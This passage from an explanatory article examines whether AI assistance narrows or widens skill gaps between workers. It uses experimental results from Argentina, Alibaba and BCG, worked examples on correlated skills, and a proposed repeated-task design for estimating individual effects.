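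Profits measure something different from graded quality, and entrepreneurs also face a different task. In the Argentine email experiment, everyone had the same problem, all the facts they needed, and a question with an identifiable answer. An entrepreneur has to decide which problem to ask about, tell the assistant what matters about the business, and choose which suggestions to spend money on. If weak entrepreneurs are worse at those decisions, sound general advice can still lead them to a bad investment. This is an interpretation, since the results alone don't show why the two groups diverged.

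The best evidence that AI narrows the gaps between workers therefore comes from self-contained tasks where it can produce most of the answer, while the best evidence that it widens them comes from open-ended work where people must choose the problem and judge the advice. Much knowledge work combines the two. An analyst may get a clear brief for one section of a report, but for another have to work out what the client needs to know.

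AI's effect on a gap between workers also depends on how their skills on different tasks are correlated. Benzell and Myers, whose model the Argentine researchers cite, argue that this correlation helps explain the mixed evidence. Suppose a report's grade is the sum of an analysis score and a writing score, and that AI raises everyone's writing score to 8 but doesn't change their analysis scores.

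| Worker | Analysis | Writing without AI | Total without AI | Total with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 8 | 7 | 15 | 16 |
| Dev | 5 | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Emma | 8 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| Farid | 5 | 7 | 12 | 13 |

Carla is better than Dev at both analysis and writing, and AI halves the gap between them from six points to three. Emma and Farid score the same without AI because Emma is better at analysis and Farid is better at writing. AI removes Farid's advantage in writing, which puts Emma three points ahead. A new model that also did the analysis well would close both gaps, so the gap between two workers can widen as AI improves and then narrow again.

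Differences in adoption can strengthen or reverse any of these effects. At Alibaba, the weakest agents used the assistant about twice as often as the strongest, which increased its equalising effect. In Argentina, 81% of the less-educated participants with access used the AI tool, compared with 86% of the more educated, even though it was built into the page and everyone had a tutorial. This gap may be larger in workplaces where people have to find a tool, pay for it or persuade a manager to allow it.

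### How many people does AI harm?

Comparing skill groups, however precisely, doesn't show how many individuals would have done better without AI. In most trials, each person does a given task either with AI or without it, so researchers don't see the same person's result both ways. Random assignment lets them estimate well how a whole group would have done under each condition, but not which people did better or worse because of AI.

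In the strategy case at BCG, 84.4% of consultants without AI chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and no training. GPT-4 may have caused 13.8% of consultants to choose the wrong brand and helped no one. But the averages would be the same if everyone who got the case wrong with GPT-4 (29.4%) would have been right without it, and GPT-4 led everyone who would otherwise have been wrong (15.6%) to the right answer.

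| | Right without AI | Right with AI | Share AI harmed | Share AI helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCG strategy case | 84.4% | 70.6% | 14–29% | 0–16% |
| Root cause, less-educated Argentines | 49.5% | 84.1% | 0–16% | 35–51% |

In the Argentine experiment, AI produced a very large average gain, but it could have caused up to one in six of the less-educated participants to miss an answer they would have found alone. A larger trial would estimate the averages more precisely, but the ranges for how many people AI helped or harmed would stay about as wide. Grouping people by earlier skill can narrow these ranges somewhat. For example, if a group of consultants almost never got such cases wrong without AI, then AI could have corrected the answers of very few of them.

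A change in the spread of grades also shows that AI affected people differently, because the spread would stay the same if everyone's grade changed by the same amount. In Klier's experiment at an industrial company, grades for finding information fell on average with AI and became more uneven, which implies that AI lowered some people's grades more than others'. But an unchanged spread doesn't show that AI affected everyone equally, since AI could raise half the grades and lower the other half without changing the overall distribution.

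Estimating the effect of AI on an individual worker requires repeated tasks. A researcher could give each person a series of similar assignments and decide at random, before each one, whether the person may use AI. The difference between the person's average grades with AI allowed and not allowed would estimate their average gain. Random assignment would keep the estimate from being biased by people choosing to use AI for easier or harder work. To estimate the effect of heavier use, the researcher could randomly vary the amount of AI content.

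Estimating how AI affects an individual worker requires many tasks. Suppose the standard deviation of a worker's grades across tasks is one point, and AI truly raises them by half a point. With ten tasks done with AI and ten without, the estimated gain has a standard error of about 0.45, and AI would appear to harm the worker 13% of the time. With 50 tasks of each kind, the standard error falls to 0.2 and the chance of that mistake to less than 1%. With a random-slopes model, researchers can use fewer tasks per worker, from many workers, to estimate what share of workers AI harms on average, even when they can't reliably identify which ones.

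Results from this design are harder to interpret because people's unaided grades may rise if they learn methods from the AI, or fall if they come to rely on it. A separate group that never gets AI would show whether unaided work is changing.

The result would still be an average over tasks. A worker who gains half a point on average might gain two points on summaries and lose one on forecasts. To find out which tasks that person should do without AI, the researcher would have to randomise AI use within each type of task and include enough assignments of each type.
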